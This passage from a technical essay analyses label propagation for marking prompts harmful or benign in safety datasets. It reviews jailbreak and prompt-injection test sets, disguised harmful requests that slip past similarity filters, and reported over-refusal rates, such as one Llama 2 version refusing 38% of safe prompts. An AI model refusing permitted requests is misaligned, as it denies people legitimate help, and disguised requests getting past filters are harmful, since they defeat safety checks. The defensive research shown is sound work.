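Extra expert labels are most valuable for seeds with high reach. If experts make independent mistakes 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. For a seed with a reach of 500, two extra labels therefore reduce the expected movement caused by errors by 36, from 50 to 14. For a seed with a reach of 10, they reduce it by only 0.72.

Those labels could instead have gone to new items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) treats more items and more raters per item as a trade-off to optimise, but its framework is for test sets that capture human disagreement. For propagation, *Probabilistic Label Spreading* (Klees, Riedlinger and Böddecker, 2026) gives theoretical support for spreading annotations across many items. It proves that single, uncertain annotations can yield accurate label probabilities even as the average number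 of annotations per item approaches zero. It assumes that labels vary smoothly across the embedding space, and it tests the method on images.

For harmful content, it makes sense to have one expert label most seeds and several experts label the few with the greatest reach. The extra experts should have different backgrounds, because three people who all misread "haircut" will all choose the wrong label. When experts still disagree after discussing an item, the team can use the share who voted harmful as the seed's label. The equations work with any number from 0 to 1, so a two-to-one vote for "harmful" becomes 0.67 and the uncertainty spreads to nearby items.

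### Checking each seed against the others

A leave-one-out check removes one expert label, works out the score that the remaining seeds would give the item, and compares the two. The calculation doesn't require a new solution of the whole problem. Let a be the weighted average of the scores of seed j's neighbours while the seed is clamped at y_j. Let r be the chance that a walk leaving the seed returns to it before reaching another. The leave-one-out score is

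(a − r y_j) / (1 − r)

When C is labelled harmful in the example, its only neighbour has a score of 0.75 and r is 0.5, so the leave-one-out score is 0.5. The other seeds provide no evidence about whether C's label is right.

The check can flag a correct label when the harm is rare. If C and B are both benign, A is the only harmful seed in the graph. Its leave-one-out score is 0, whatever the edge weights are, because every remaining label is benign. That score differs from A's label as much as possible, even if the expert was correct. The same can happen to the only example of one kind of harm in a region of benign prompts.

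The check can also miss mistakes that are clustered. If experts have mislabelled ten neighbouring seeds in the same way, removing one leaves nine others that support the wrong label, so all ten can pass.

Valko, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions*, developed a related check for data where every item already has a label. With hard clamping, labels in such data can't spread past immediate neighbours, so the method becomes a weighted vote of nearest neighbours. They soften the clamping so that labels spread further, and they rank items by the gap between the given label and the resulting score. An isolated item may be far from everything but still much closer to the opposite class, which can make the method overconfident that its label is wrong. They add a sink to reduce this overconfidence.

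In their tests on three artificial datasets, they flipped 3% of the labels at random and compared each method's ranking with the true order of suspicion. A score of 50% means a random order:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted nearest neighbours | 66.6% | 64.6% | 60.5% |
| Soft harmonic check | 81.3% | 82.4% | 63.0% |

Valko and colleagues also used the check to look for unusual decisions about tests and drugs in hospital records. Three clinicians judged each of 222 cases, and the soft harmonic ranking matched their majority view better than the nearest-neighbour vote did. This is better evidence than tests with randomly flipped labels, though an unusual medical decision is not the same as a labelling mistake.

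Any such check has the most trouble with correctly labelled seeds that have a near-duplicate with the opposite label, because the correct labels can look like errors. Suppose experts have correctly labelled three of the lock prompts: the locked-out person's request and the question about how a lock works as benign, and the request to enter a neighbour's flat as harmful. With a bandwidth of 0.5 and no other edges, the locked-out person's request has a leave-one-out score of 0.75, which contradicts its benign label. The request to enter the neighbour's flat has a score of 0, which contradicts its harmful label.

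A disputed label should therefore go back to an expert, along with the seeds that contradict it, rather than be changed automatically, because even strong disputes can be mistaken. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* found that when language models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the label was a human error in just over two thirds of cases. Deleting every disputed seed would also remove correct labels, including some of the few that separate a harmful request from a similar benign one.

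## What two similar prompts with opposite labels do to the solution

Harm scores can be wrong even when the expert labels are correct, if a harmful prompt and a benign lookalike have almost the same embedding. The scores depend on whether experts have labelled one of the two prompts, neither or both, and the averaging rule gives them exactly in each case. Below, w is the weight of the edge between the two prompts, and the cutoff is 0.5.

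### When one of the two is a seed

Suppose the harmful prompt is a seed and the benign one is unlabelled. The benign prompt's other edges have a total weight of m and lead to items that score 0. Its own score is then

f = (w × 1 + m × 0) / (w + m) = w / (w + m)

so the method labels it harmful whenever w is greater than m. The request from the locked-out person is a case of this, with w = 0.698 and m = 0.237. If the other neighbours have an average score of v instead of 0, the mistake happens whenever w exceeds m(1 − 2v). With v = 0.2, w needs to be only 0.6 times m.

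Gaussian weights never exceed 1, so a single harmful seed, however close, cannot cause a benign prompt to be mislabeled if the prompt's edges to items scoring 0 have a total weight above 1. The combined weight of several harmful seeds can still exceed that total.

The same algebra applies to a harmful prompt beside a benign seed. If the prompt's other edges lead to items that score 1, its score is m/(w + m), and the method labels it benign whenever w is greater than m. A harmful request reworded to resemble a harmless one can easily meet this condition, because the rewording moves it closer to benign prompts and further from other harmful ones.

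### When neither is a seed

Now suppose both prompts are unlabelled. Prompt a is harmful and prompt b is benign, and each has other edges of total weight m. The items at the far ends of those edges have average scores of v_a and v_b. The averaging rule gives two equations:

(w + m) f_a = w f_b + m v_a

(w + m) f_b = w f_a + m v_b

Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference between the scores:

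f_a − f_b = m (v_a − v_b) / (2w + m)

Adding the two equations gives f_a + f_b = v_a + v_b, so the edge between the prompts brings their scores closer together without changing their average.

With w = 10, m = 1, v_a = 0.9 and v_b = 0.1, the scores are about 0.519 and 0.481. Only the ratio of w to m matters, so w = 1 and m = 0.1 give the same result. The scores are in the right order, but the cutoff must fall within the 0.038 gap between them to separate the two prompts. If v_a were 0.7, the scores would be about 0.414 and 0.386, and the method would label both prompts benign. Without the edge between them, the prompts would score 0.7 and 0.1, and both labels would be correct.

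How severe this is in practice depends heavily on the bandwidth. Take two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.99, which puts them 0.14 apart, and give each of them 14 other neighbours at a distance of 0.6:

| Bandwidth | w | m | Benign prompt beside a harmful seed | Two unlabelled prompts (v_a = 0.9, v_b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.607 | 0.0017 | 0.997 | 0.5006 and 0.4994 |
| 0.5 | 0.923 | 3.32 | 0.218 | 0.757 and 0.243 |
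| 2 | 0.995 | 12.8 | 0.072 | 0.846 and 0.154 |

At a bandwidth of 0.5 or more, the other neighbours easily outweigh the near-duplicate. But the table assumes that those neighbours mostly have the right scores and that the two prompts have different neighbours. Near-duplicates tend to share their neighbours. An item at a distance of 0.6 from one of these prompts must be between 0.46 and 0.74 from the other, so v_a and v_b are likely to be similar.

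If the two prompts have identical neighbourhoods, both get the same score v, so one of them must be mislabelled. This score doesn't depend on w, the weight of the edge between them, so deleting that edge changes neither score. Shared neighbours are therefore a harder problem to fix than a heavy edge.

### When both are seeds

Clamping keeps the labels of both prompts fixed, so the edge between them has no effect on any other score.

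The pair can still affect the items around it. Suppose an unlabelled item has an edge of weight u to each of the two seeds, and other edges of total weight m to items that average v. Its score is

f = (u + m v) / (2u + m) = 0.5 + (v − 0.5) × m / (2u + m)

The two seeds' labels average 0.5, so together they act like the sink node that Kveton and colleagues add to the graph. They move the item's score towards 0.5 but never past it, and an item with no other neighbours scores exactly 0.5. With u = m = 1 and v = 0, the item scores 0.33, which is still benign at a cutoff of 0.5, but a team that had lowered its cutoff to 0.3 would flag it.

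Few items are equally close to both seeds, and a narrow bandwidth exaggerates small differences in distance. An item 0.30 from the harmful seed and 0.35 from the benign one would get a harm score of 0.53 from the two seeds at a bandwidth of 0.5, but 0.69 at a bandwidth of 0.2. The second score looks like a fairly clear judgement, but it comes from a 0.05 difference in distance that may have nothing to do with harm.

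### A limit on any rule based on distance

Some of this trouble is not specific to harmonic propagation. Take any rule that gives each point in the embedding space a score, and call the largest change in score per unit of distance its slope (mathematicians call this the Lipschitz constant). Suppose the rule has to place two points on opposite sides of a cutoff c, each at least γ away from it. One score is then at least c + γ and the other at most c − γ, so they differ by at least 2γ. If the points are δ apart,

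slope ≥ 2γ / δ

A rule that gives two prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.1 needs a slope of at least 5.7 if the prompts are 0.14 apart, but only 0.67 if they are 1.2 apart. In *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2018) prove the same inequality as a lower bound on distance. If a rule of slope L gives one class scores of at least 1 and the other at most −1, the classes must be at least 2/L apart.

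Close pairs can still be separated under this limit. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) shows that if different classes are always at least 2r apart, a rule with a local slope of 1/r can label everything correctly. As r shrinks, the rule has to become steeper, which makes it sensitive to differences that don't matter. The faithful rewrites in Adeola's experiment had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to their originals, which corresponds to a distance of 0.58. Over that distance, a slope of 5.7 allows the score to change by up to 3.3, more than three times the 0-to-1 scale.

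A rule that is too smooth makes the opposite mistake. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, it was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer if the brightness of each pixel changed by up to 0.4. The researchers then made changes within that limit that led human judges to see a different digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The study used images and a trained classifier, but the cause is relevant to propagation, which also favours similar answers for items that are close together.

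Harmonic scores can be steep, but mainly near seeds. Calder, García Trillos and Lewicka (2020), in *Lipschitz regularity of graph Laplacians on random data clouds*, prove a bound for graphs that join items within a distance of about ε. If there is no seed within 7r of a point, two items within r of that point have scores that differ by at most

C (d + ε |ln ε|) / r

where d is the distance between them and C is an unspecified constant. The bound holds with high probability for a large random sample from a smooth surface, with ε much smaller than r. Near-duplicates are usually closer together than ε, so the second term dominates for them, and the theorem can't say exactly how alike their scores will be. It does say that the possible difference shrinks in proportion as the nearest seed gets further away. A pair far from any expert label will therefore have nearly equal scores.

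### A poor embedding or missing context

Two prompts can be close because this embedding doesn't capture the difference between them. They can also be close, or identical, because the difference isn't in the text. A better embedding can help only with the first problem.

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares two ways of ranking safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, using the same embeddings. The first ranks responses by their similarity to the average safe response, and the second by their position along the line from the average unsafe response to the average safe one. On 1,743 held-out pairs, a small embedding model ranked the safe response first 48.3% of the time with the first method and 73.1% with the second. The embeddings contained information about safety that plain similarity didn't use.

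The gain was smaller on a second dataset, where the chance that a random safe response outranked a random unsafe one rose from 51–55% to 59–62%, depending on the embedding model. A classifier using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, reached 56%. So these embeddings contained some of the missing distinction between safe and unsafe responses, but probably not enough to separate most pairs.

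Text can also make the difference clear to a human reader. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same and only the intent changes. Four annotators confirmed the intended reading of the benign and malicious versions every time. An embedding that placed those versions together would omit a difference in intent that the words express. *SafetyPairs* (2025) provides more than 1,500 pairs of images that differ only in the features that determine whether they are safe.

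A team that could separate every pair of near-duplicates with opposite labels by improving the embedding would already have solved the labelling problem. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance that always places items with the same label closer together than items with different labels. They prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because with such a distance, copying the label of the nearest example would always give the right answer. Propagation doesn't need a perfect distance, since it can tolerate some misplaced items.

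No slope is steep enough to separate two prompts that differ only in context the embedding leaves out. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 harmful-sounding queries with both a safe context and an unsafe one. About 21 people judged each of the resulting 900 items, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the dataset. An embedding of the query alone puts both versions at the same point, so the distance δ between them is zero.

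Prompts often omit intent in this way. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a technical question about fireworks that could come from a professional, a student or someone planning harm. They conclude that nobody can determine the intent from the prompt, and instead train OpenAI's models to judge whether the answer would be safe.

Sometimes the missing fact is available, and the team can include it in what it embeds. *SameFact* (2026) contains 300 pairs of records in which an AI agent is about to take the same action, but one fact, such as whether anyone authorised it, makes the action safe in one record and unsafe in the other. Embedding the whole record could distinguish the two cases, which embedding the action alone cannot do, but a single changed fact in a long text may move the embedding very little, as Adeola's altered copies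 suggest. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) pairs the same prompt with different images, one of which makes it safe and the other unsafe.

In other cases the label depends on who is reading. *Safe for Whom?*, a study of financial and health advice from AI models, found that evaluators who knew nothing about the user rated responses 5 out of 7 for safety. When evaluators knew the user was highly vulnerable, they rated the same responses 3. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate posts about eight social groups. Members of the group being discussed and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Adding the surrounding conversation also changed some labels. It tended to make posts about Muslims, women and Black people look more toxic and posts about the other groups look less toxic.

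A simple way to tell the two problems apart is to show experts exactly the text that the embedding model received. If they can label it correctly, the problem is the embedding, but if they ask who wrote the prompt or what happened before it, the problem is missing context. When identical texts have different correct labels, the most useful harm score is the share of cases in which the text is harmful, but no cutoff on that score can label every case correctly.

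### When one pair misleads a whole region

A wrong score at one prompt usually has little effect beyond its immediate neighbours if there are correctly labelled seeds nearby. It can spread further in a region without seeds. The items just outside such a region limit the scores inside it in the same way that seeds do, by a principle that Doyle and Snell (2000) prove in *Random walks and electric networks*. If there is only one such item, every prompt in the region gets that item's score.

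With several links, the rules for combining resistors in *Planar maps, random walks and circle packing* (2018) give the answer. When the edges inside a region are very strong, all its prompts have about the same score:

f = (total weight to harmful seeds) / (total weight to all seeds)

This is the formula for one prompt beside a harmful seed, applied to the whole region.

Suppose 200 benign prompts come from one template, and experts have labelled none of them. An edge of weight 0.9 connects one of them to a harmful near-duplicate, which is a seed. The group's only other outside edges lead to benign seeds and have a total weight of 0.5. All 200 prompts score 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, and the method labels them all harmful, although every expert label is correct.

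If the near-duplicate were unlabelled and connected to a harmful seed by another edge of weight 0.9, the two edges in a row would act like one edge of weight 0.45, because their resistances add. The region would then score 0.47, just on the benign side. An expert-labelled benign seed inside the region, with a degree of 10, would have a much larger effect, lowering the original score from 0.64 to about 0.08.

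A narrow bandwidth also lets mistakes spread. Zhu and colleagues show that as the bandwidth approaches zero, the unlabelled item closest to any labelled item receives its label and joins the labelled set, and the process repeats. A single label copied between a harmful prompt and a benign lookalike can therefore spread far into the wrong region. In their artificial example, a few points connected a dense grid to a sparser one, and each grid had one labelled point. With a very small bandwidth, the dense grid's label spread into the sparser grid, while a suitable bandwidth kept the two labels separate.

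Many close pairs can together cause labelling errors that no single pair would. In the earlier example, edges of total weight 100 connect two large groups, one harmful and one benign. With 20 seeds in each group, and degrees of 5 for harmful seeds and 10 for benign ones, the harmful group scores 0.60 and the benign group 0.20. Adding 200 pairs of unlabelled near-duplicates, each with an edge of weight 0.9 from one group to the other, changes these scores to 0.46 and 0.27, and the method labels every unlabelled harmful prompt benign. Removing any one of those pairs would barely change the scores, so a team that tested them one at a time would not find the cause.

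## What experiments show about lookalike prompts in safety data

No published study appears to have tested propagation directly on adversarial prompts. To do so, researchers would hide most of the labels in a labeled collection, propagate from the rest, and count the mistakes on benign lookalikes and on disguised harmful requests. D'Sa and colleagues did something close to this with hateful tweets, but nobody had written those tweets to fool a classifier.

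Two safety filters use related methods, but neither tests label propagation across a graph of prompts. *HoloAegis* (2026) compares each new prompt with the centres of clusters of safe and unsafe prompts, and cites earlier Laplacian methods as part of its basis. Labels travel only one step, from the clusters to each new prompt, because new prompts don't affect one another's scores. *GuardNet* (2025) detects attacks with a neural network that takes graphs as input, but each graph represents the internal structure of a single prompt and has no edges to other prompts.

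The available evidence therefore comes from tests of separate parts of the method. Comparing a prompt with labelled examples shows whether an edge to a seed carries useful information. A vote among several labelled neighbours is closer to the full method, because it applies the averaging rule to a prompt whose neighbours are all seeds. Looking for a safety direction in the embeddings shows whether they contain safety information at all. Only mathematical analysis covers what happens when unlabelled prompts pass scores to one another over many rounds.

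### How the test sets build their lookalikes

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand for *XSTest*, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can sound dangerous. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions of alarming terms, and private details of fictional characters. They then made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that a question about how to "kill a Python process" became one about killing a person. In the discrimination and privacy types, each unsafe prompt contrasts with two safe ones.

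These prompts badly misled some language models of the time. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to models reacting too strongly to particular words.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same topics. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a question about businesses that have misused donations.

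Both sets are good tests of a language model but poorly suited to testing a graph. Röttger and colleagues deliberately varied the vocabulary and sentence structure within each type, and every harmful request in *JailbreakBench* is unique, so a safe prompt's nearest neighbor in these sets may well be its unsafe partner. In a real log of user requests, the question about a Python process would have hundreds of other programming questions around it, most of them benign, and their labels could outweigh the unsafe partner's. A poor result on either set would therefore exaggerate how often propagation fails on ordinary traffic.

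WildJailbreak is much larger. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes its four types of prompt:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Requests in the style of an attack | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the plain requests. The harmful ones cover 13 risk categories. The benign ones either contain words typical of unsafe prompts or discuss sensitive topics harmlessly, an approach taken from XSTest. Language models then rewrote requests of both kinds in the style of real attacks. One of the rewritten benign requests is a question about whether left-handed people face disadvantages, worded as if to disguise its purpose.

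Harmful and benign prompts went through the same rewriting, so the style of an attack is weak evidence of whether the request is harmful. An embedding that mainly captures style would place harmful and benign rewrites together, though one that captures the underlying subject might keep many of them apart. *WildTeaming at Scale* does not measure which of these happens.

A model trained only on harmful prompts, both plain and disguised, refused 54.4% of 250 held-out benign prompts written in the style of attacks, compared with 1.6% for a model also trained on benign prompts of both kinds. A model trained only on plain prompts gave harmful answers to 57.5% of the disguised harmful prompts, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on all four types. Label propagation could therefore seriously damage a training set if it mislabelled the benign rewrites or missed the disguised harmful requests.

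### Similarity to known unsafe prompts

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested the simplest kind of similarity filter. They collected 13,811 unsafe English prompts and embedded them with BGE-M3, a multilingual model. The filter scores each new prompt by its cosine similarity to the closest prompt in this set and blocks it if the score is above a threshold.

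They measured the scores by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one 0.5. They also set the threshold to allow at most 1% false alarms and counted how many unsafe prompts the filter caught. The results for English were:

| Test set | AUC | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from the same source as the reference set | 0.829 | 25.6% |
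| Prompt injections from another source | 0.993 | 91.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 23.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 3.3% |

The two prompt-injection sets consist mainly of attacks that follow familiar templates. Aegis 2.0, a dataset from Nvidia, covers hate speech, violence, self-harm and other harms, in prompts that often follow no template. Two other embedding models caught only 3.9% and 3.8% of its unsafe prompts, so the choice of BGE-M3 does not explain the low detection rate.

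In a collection of 10,000 prompts with 100 harmful ones, the filter would wrongly flag 99 benign prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would also find about 92 of the harmful prompts if they resembled the second set of prompt injections, but only three if they resembled Aegis 2.0.

The filter's AUC was almost the same on JailbreakBench and Aegis 2.0, but it caught seven times as many unsafe prompts on JailbreakBench. This can happen because AUC measures the whole ranking, and the number of prompts caught at a strict threshold depends only on the top of it. The JailbreakBench AUC also has a margin of error of about 0.08, because it comes from 100 prompts of each kind.

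A larger reference set caught more unsafe prompts but also wrongly flagged more safe ones. In a further test on the first set of prompt injections, the filter with a quarter of the references caught 94.8% of unsafe English prompts and wrongly flagged 63.2% of safe ones. With all the references, it caught 98.1% and wrongly flagged 80.1%. The filter scores a prompt by its highest similarity to any reference, so adding references can raise that score but never lower it.

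Propagation doesn't have this weakness, at least not in the same form. Alanova and colleagues used no safe references, so nothing lowered the score of a benign prompt that resembled an unsafe one. In a graph that also had benign seeds, the score would reflect the influence of both kinds. The Alanova results are good evidence that closeness to a harmful example is a weak sign of harm in varied data, but they probably understate how well a graph with both kinds of seed could do.

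### Votes among labelled neighbours

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a filter that does use both labels. One part of the filter uses MiniLM, a small model, to embed 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts from Aegis 2.0. For each new prompt, it finds the 13 nearest of these 100 examples and computes the share that are unsafe, giving closer examples more weight. This is the harmonic score of a prompt whose only neighbours are 13 seeds, except that the formula for the weights is different.

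On long prompts from Aegis 2.0, these votes had an AUC of 0.811 in one run and 0.758 in another, far better than the 0.615 that Alanova and colleagues obtained on the same dataset with 138 times as many references. Having safe examples probably helped, as did taking the examples from the same dataset as the test prompts. The prompts were also more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and Ronchetti found signs of a harmful topic at their beginning, middle and end, which makes them easier to recognise than a one-line request. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

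Near-copies don't explain the result. Ronchetti removed any test prompt that matched one of the 100 examples or shared its first 200 characters.

The same kind of vote failed in a second task, where the label depended on logic. The filter had to decide whether an answer agreed with a passage of text. The embedding votes had an AUC of about 0.52, even on texts short enough for MiniLM to read in full. On those short texts, votes based on the internal states of a language model given instructions describing the task reached 0.99. An answer that contradicts a passage usually has the same subject as one that agrees with it, just as a request to enter a neighbour's flat has the same subject as a request from someone locked out.

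The most useful number for propagation would be the share of prompts whose nearest neighbour has the same safety label, rather than an AUC for votes. No one appears to have published this share for adversarial prompts. It would be easy to calculate with an embedding model, since XSTest and WildJailbreak already have labels.

The most relevant measurement of lookalikes uses images rather than prompts. *SafetyPairs* reports that its opposite-label image pairs were closer together in the embedding of CLIP, a widely used image model, than the most similar opposite-label images in an older dataset. A CLIP-based guard classifier made more errors on closer pairs. This is consistent with the limit on distance-based rules, although the errors came from a trained classifier rather than label propagation on a graph.

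### Holding the prompt fixed

A detector can score well by recognising topic instead of harm, for example if most unsafe responses in a test concern weapons and most safe ones concern cooking. Kadadekar's comparison of closeness and direction removes much of this advantage, because the safe and unsafe responses in its two human-labelled datasets answer the same prompts. A jury of language models labelled the third dataset, Aegis 2.0, in which responses were not matched by prompt.

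The AUC here is the chance that a safe response ranks above an unsafe one. The ranges cover four embedding models:

| Dataset | Closeness to average safe response | Position along unsafe-to-safe line | Trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.509–0.545 | 0.588–0.622 | 0.632–0.695 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.457–0.501 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.733–0.843 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.358–0.405 | 0.754–0.793 | 0.818–0.857 |

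Closeness to the average safe response was nearly useless on the human-labelled data and worse than chance on Aegis 2.0.

To see how this can happen, let s be the average safe embedding and u the average unsafe one. With embeddings of length 1, the average safe response beats the average unsafe response on closeness to s by

(‖s‖² − s·u) / ‖s‖

which can be negative. On position along the line from u to s, the difference is ‖s − u‖², which can't be.

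Suppose one coordinate measures topic and another measures safety, with s = (0.80, 0.10) and u = (0.85, −0.10). The average closeness to s is 0.806 for safe responses and 0.831 for unsafe ones, so the unsafe responses look safer, but only because they lie slightly further along the topic coordinate. The direction from u to s lies mostly along the safety coordinate, so scoring responses along it ranks the safe ones higher on average.

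A similarity graph uses individual neighbours instead of averages, but its topic coordinates can also outweigh the safety coordinate. Suppose a harmful item is surrounded by seeds whose embeddings differ from its own by 0.6 in topic and style, and the benign seeds differ by a further 0.2 in the safety direction. The distances are 0.600 to a harmful seed and 0.632 to a benign one, so at a bandwidth of 0.5 the weights are 0.237 and 0.202. With equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds, the item scores 0.54. If only nine of 20 seeds are harmful, it scores 0.49, and the method labels it benign.

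A linear classifier can use the 0.2 difference alone and ignore the rest. Narrowing the bandwidth would magnify that difference, but it would also magnify accidental differences in topic and style. An embedding can therefore contain a safety signal that propagation barely uses, so a team might retrain the embedding model on safety labels before propagating labels.

The signal in these embeddings was also modest. Using MiniLM, Kadadekar set a threshold meant to accept only 5% of the unsafe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF. At that threshold, the score based on the line accepted only 17.0% of the safe responses, and the score based on closeness accepted 6.1%.

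Propagation normally starts with both safe and unsafe seeds, which gives it one advantage over the rule that failed. Kadadekar found that every score comparing safe responses with another group did better than closeness to the safe average alone. Between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe responses were enough to recover most of the improvement. This supports giving experts examples from both sides of the boundary, but the experiment compared averages, so it can't show how accurate a graph would be.

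### Benign prompts placed near harmful ones

Benign lookalikes cause false alarms, and how many depends heavily on where a test gets its benign prompts. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The researchers used one of a language model's middle layers to measure how uncertain the model was about each next word as it read a prompt, and treated the trend in this uncertainty as a sign of harmful intent. The method has no graph and doesn't compare prompts by distance.

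They first compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of benign prompts, one of ordinary conversations and one from WildJailbreak. They then replaced the benign prompts with those from JailbreakBench:

| Language model | Average AUC with the first two benign sets | With JailbreakBench's benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma | 0.759 | 0.436 |

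An AUC below 0.5 means the method usually ranked a benign prompt as more suspicious than a harmful one. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the method responded to how prompts are constructed rather than whether they are harmful.

WildJailbreak's creators designed its benign prompts to look suspicious, but these were easier to separate from the harmful prompts than ordinary conversations were. The difficulty of a set of lookalikes can therefore depend on the method, and the collapse on JailbreakBench doesn't mean that embeddings will fail equally badly there. Alanova and colleagues got 0.618 on the full JailbreakBench set, which is poor but above chance.

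When harmful and benign prompts come from different datasets, a method can score highly by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A graph built from the same mixture could have very high edge agreement for the same reason, then fail when both kinds of prompt come from one source. A useful test of propagation would include benign prompts that match the harmful ones in topic and style.

### Harmful prompts placed near benign ones

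Disguised requests cause the opposite mistake. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) compared a language model's internal states for 60 benign prompts, 60 openly harmful ones and a similarly small sample of disguised ones. In an early layer, the disguised prompts were closer to the harmful group. In deeper layers they moved towards the centre of the benign group, and in the final layer they were between the two. A graph built from an early layer could therefore give these prompts different neighbours from one built from a late layer.

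This was a small illustration, and it used attack methods already known to work on language models. A text embedding may also arrange the prompts differently. But *Reflex-Guard* reports something similar for the BGE embeddings. Encoded harmful requests looked like benign text until the filter decoded them. The trained classifier gave another family of disguised prompts such low harm probabilities that the researchers had to lower the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.03 to detect them well. A cutoff that low can also flag many more harmless prompts.

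A disguised prompt that gets a low harm score from its benign neighbours is harder to find afterwards than a false alarm. Suppose propagation flags 1,000 of 100,000 prompts, and 200 of the flagged prompts are benign. An expert who checks 100 flagged prompts at random will find about 20 mistakes. If 200 harmful prompts are among the 99,000 labelled benign, an expert who checks 500 of those at random will find about one.

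Low catch rates on Aegis 2.0 have a different cause. Its harmful prompts need not be disguised, and many may be far from every unsafe prompt in the reference set. Adding seeds that cover those kinds of harm could help. It would help less with disguised prompts, whose embeddings can stay close to benign text however many openly harmful prompts the experts have labelled.

### Which labels count as correct

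Some apparent mistakes in these tests may be due to disputable labels. In *Paved with True Intents*, annotators reviewed prompts from WildGuardMix, another collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and disagreed with 27.5% of the original labels. They changed labels from safe to harmful more often for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for ordinary ones (7.0%). The paper suggests that disguises mislead automated labelling more than they mislead people. If the annotators were right, a test using the original labels would count a propagation method's correct flags on the prompts they relabelled as harmful as false alarms.

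The choice between labelling prompts and labelling whole exchanges can matter even more. Mishra and colleagues found that the two kinds of label agreed in only about half of their cases. Agreement was low mainly because about 53% of the prompts had a malicious label, while only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. At those rates, agreement could not have been higher than about 51%.

The same numbers imply that roughly 97% of the harmful responses came from prompts labeled malicious, but about 93% of the responses to those prompts were harmless. Even a method that propagated the prompt labels perfectly would therefore seem to raise many false alarms if it were tested on whether the exchanges were harmful.

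Mishra and colleagues used a language model to judge the responses, so they had two people check 1,050 exchanges. The prompt labels matched one person's labels in 61.1% of cases, the other's in 57.4% and the language model's in 62.8%. The two people agreed in 92.6% of cases. The mismatch therefore isn't an artefact of the automated judge. The judge rated about 16% of the exchanges in this sample as harmful, a much larger share than in the full set, which helps to explain why the prompt labels matched more often here.

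### How far a shared topic helps

Most prompts in a real collection are easier to label than the ones in these tests. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) mapped prompts from several safety test sets and found six groups that matched kinds of harm, with related subjects such as criminal planning and controlled substances next to each other. The groups had a silhouette score of 0.472, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and about 0 means overlapping ones. If experts label a few harmful prompts in such a group, the same labels are likely to fit many of the others.

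*Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) studied shared labels more directly, though not for safety. For six true-or-false questions about texts in two datasets, it measured how the distance between two texts' embeddings relates to the chance that they share an answer. The paper takes the results as support for labelling whole clusters together, which is close to the smoothness assumption. A language model gave the answers, and the texts were not attempts to mislead it.

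Some representations may bring harmful prompts closer together than text embeddings do. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes each prompt by the probabilities a language model assigns to certain first words of its reply. Harmful prompts form a tight cluster in these features, while benign ones vary widely. The features depend on how the model is about to respond, so a request about fraud can be close to one about weapons.

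Propagation would therefore plausibly label most prompts correctly, but overall accuracy can hide its failures. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 prompts are on topics with no harmful requests. The other 1,000 are on sensitive topics, and 300 of those are harmful, spread evenly so that most prompts in each topic are benign. A method that gave every prompt its topic's majority label would be 97% accurate but would miss all 300 harmful prompts.

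If the 300 harmful prompts instead came from a few attack templates with no benign imitations, they would form their own groups, and a handful of seeds could label nearly all of them. The near-perfect AUC on the second set of prompt injections suggests that some collections are like this. That advantage could easily disappear, since applying the same rewriting to harmless requests was enough to produce the 78,706 benign imitations in WildJailbreak.

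## Changing the graph or the questions put to experts

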